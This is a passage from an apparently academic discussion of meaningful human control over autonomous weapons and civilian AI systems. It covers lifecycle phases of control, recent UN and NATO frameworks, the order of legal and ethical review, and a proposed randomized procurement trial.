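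Measuring compliance with guidelines separately from compliance with moral values is a good idea because it reveals when the two conflict. Suppose the team follows the triage guidelines perfectly and the nurses still find the result wrong. A single score for "ethical behaviour" would hide this. With two scores, the hospital would see that it has to reconsider either the guidelines or the nurses' objection, but it couldn't tell from the scores which one.

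### Control from the first design to the last review

The nurses' reaction to delayed consequences is a problem for any approach that moves control to earlier decisions. According to van der Waa and colleagues, a NATO research group holds that people have meaningful control if they can make informed choices in time to bring about a desired effect or prevent an undesired one. They may have seconds to choose during an operation, or months when choosing the mission plan or the design. The definition can therefore cover the distant commander in the stadium case as well as the operator.

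A UN expert group's 2018 report, which Boulanin and colleagues use, divides a weapon's life into phases in which people can exercise this control. For the stadium system, they might do the following:

| Phase | Possible decision |
|---|---|
| Study | Require the system to show who is at each site |
| Development | Build in a camera and a way to exclude places |
| Acquisition | Test operators with planted errors and carry out the legal review |
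| Deployment | Train the operators and mark the parks and schools |
| Use | Check today's conditions, supervise and intervene |
| After use | Compare the results with what people expected and correct the system |

Boulanin and colleagues warn against treating all these phases as equally important, because a good decision during development can't replace the judgement IHL requires about a specific attack. Someone has to check on the day of the attack whether the exclusions still fit, and the earlier phases determine whether that person can do so.

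If people feel less responsible for consequences they see much later, the commander who signs an order in spring may take less care over an attack in autumn. Showing her the results of simulated attacks before she signs would shorten the delay between her decision and seeing what it could lead to. She should also have to take part in the review after the attack, so that she learns what her exclusions failed to cover. Both ideas are plausible, but the triage study did not test them.

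The NATO group's definition has an advantage over a bare right of veto because it includes information and time. However, it has no rule for conflicts between values, which more time and information may not resolve.

### Turning disagreement into a decision

Recent frameworks have adopted parts of these procedures. The UN expert group's draft of December 2025 closely resembles the SIPRI and ICRC measures. But the report that states adopted in September 2026 leaves out ethics and reliability, so a state could follow it without explaining how it weighed an ethical objection or a poor test result.

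The American directive at least leaves the decision to senior officials, who can settle a disagreement and be held responsible for the result, though they may decide badly. For civilian systems, an auditor can't use the 2025 checklist for the AI Act to determine whether a city should accept a less accurate system in return for human control.

Answering the legal, ethical and empirical questions in the right order can prevent some conflicts. Lawyers should first rule out uses that would be illegal whatever the tests show. The city should then decide, before testing, whether children count for more and how many of the system's good choices an operator may wrongly override. Otherwise it could adjust its values to suit the system it already wants. Researchers can then test operators against those standards.

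The lawyers also need to see the test results, because their legal conclusions can depend on them. If trials show that operators can use a live picture within 30 seconds, planners will find it harder to claim that providing one was not feasible. A test may also show that a safeguard the lawyers relied on doesn't work, and they then have to restart the legal review with the new evidence.

An experiment could test whether such an order improves decisions. In 2025, Simmons-Edler and colleagues called for benchmarks and failure audits of the systems, and the 2026 study of West Point cadets measured individual errors. A trial of a procedure would instead give many procurement teams the same file on a fictional system with several planted flaws, such as a missing camera or an operator who has too little time. Half the teams, chosen at random, would use the Zurich schema and the others their usual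 methods. Researchers would count the flaws each team found and the harmless features it wrongly rejected, and measure how often teams using the same method agreed. The trial would need no weapons or combat, so an army could run it before its next purchase.
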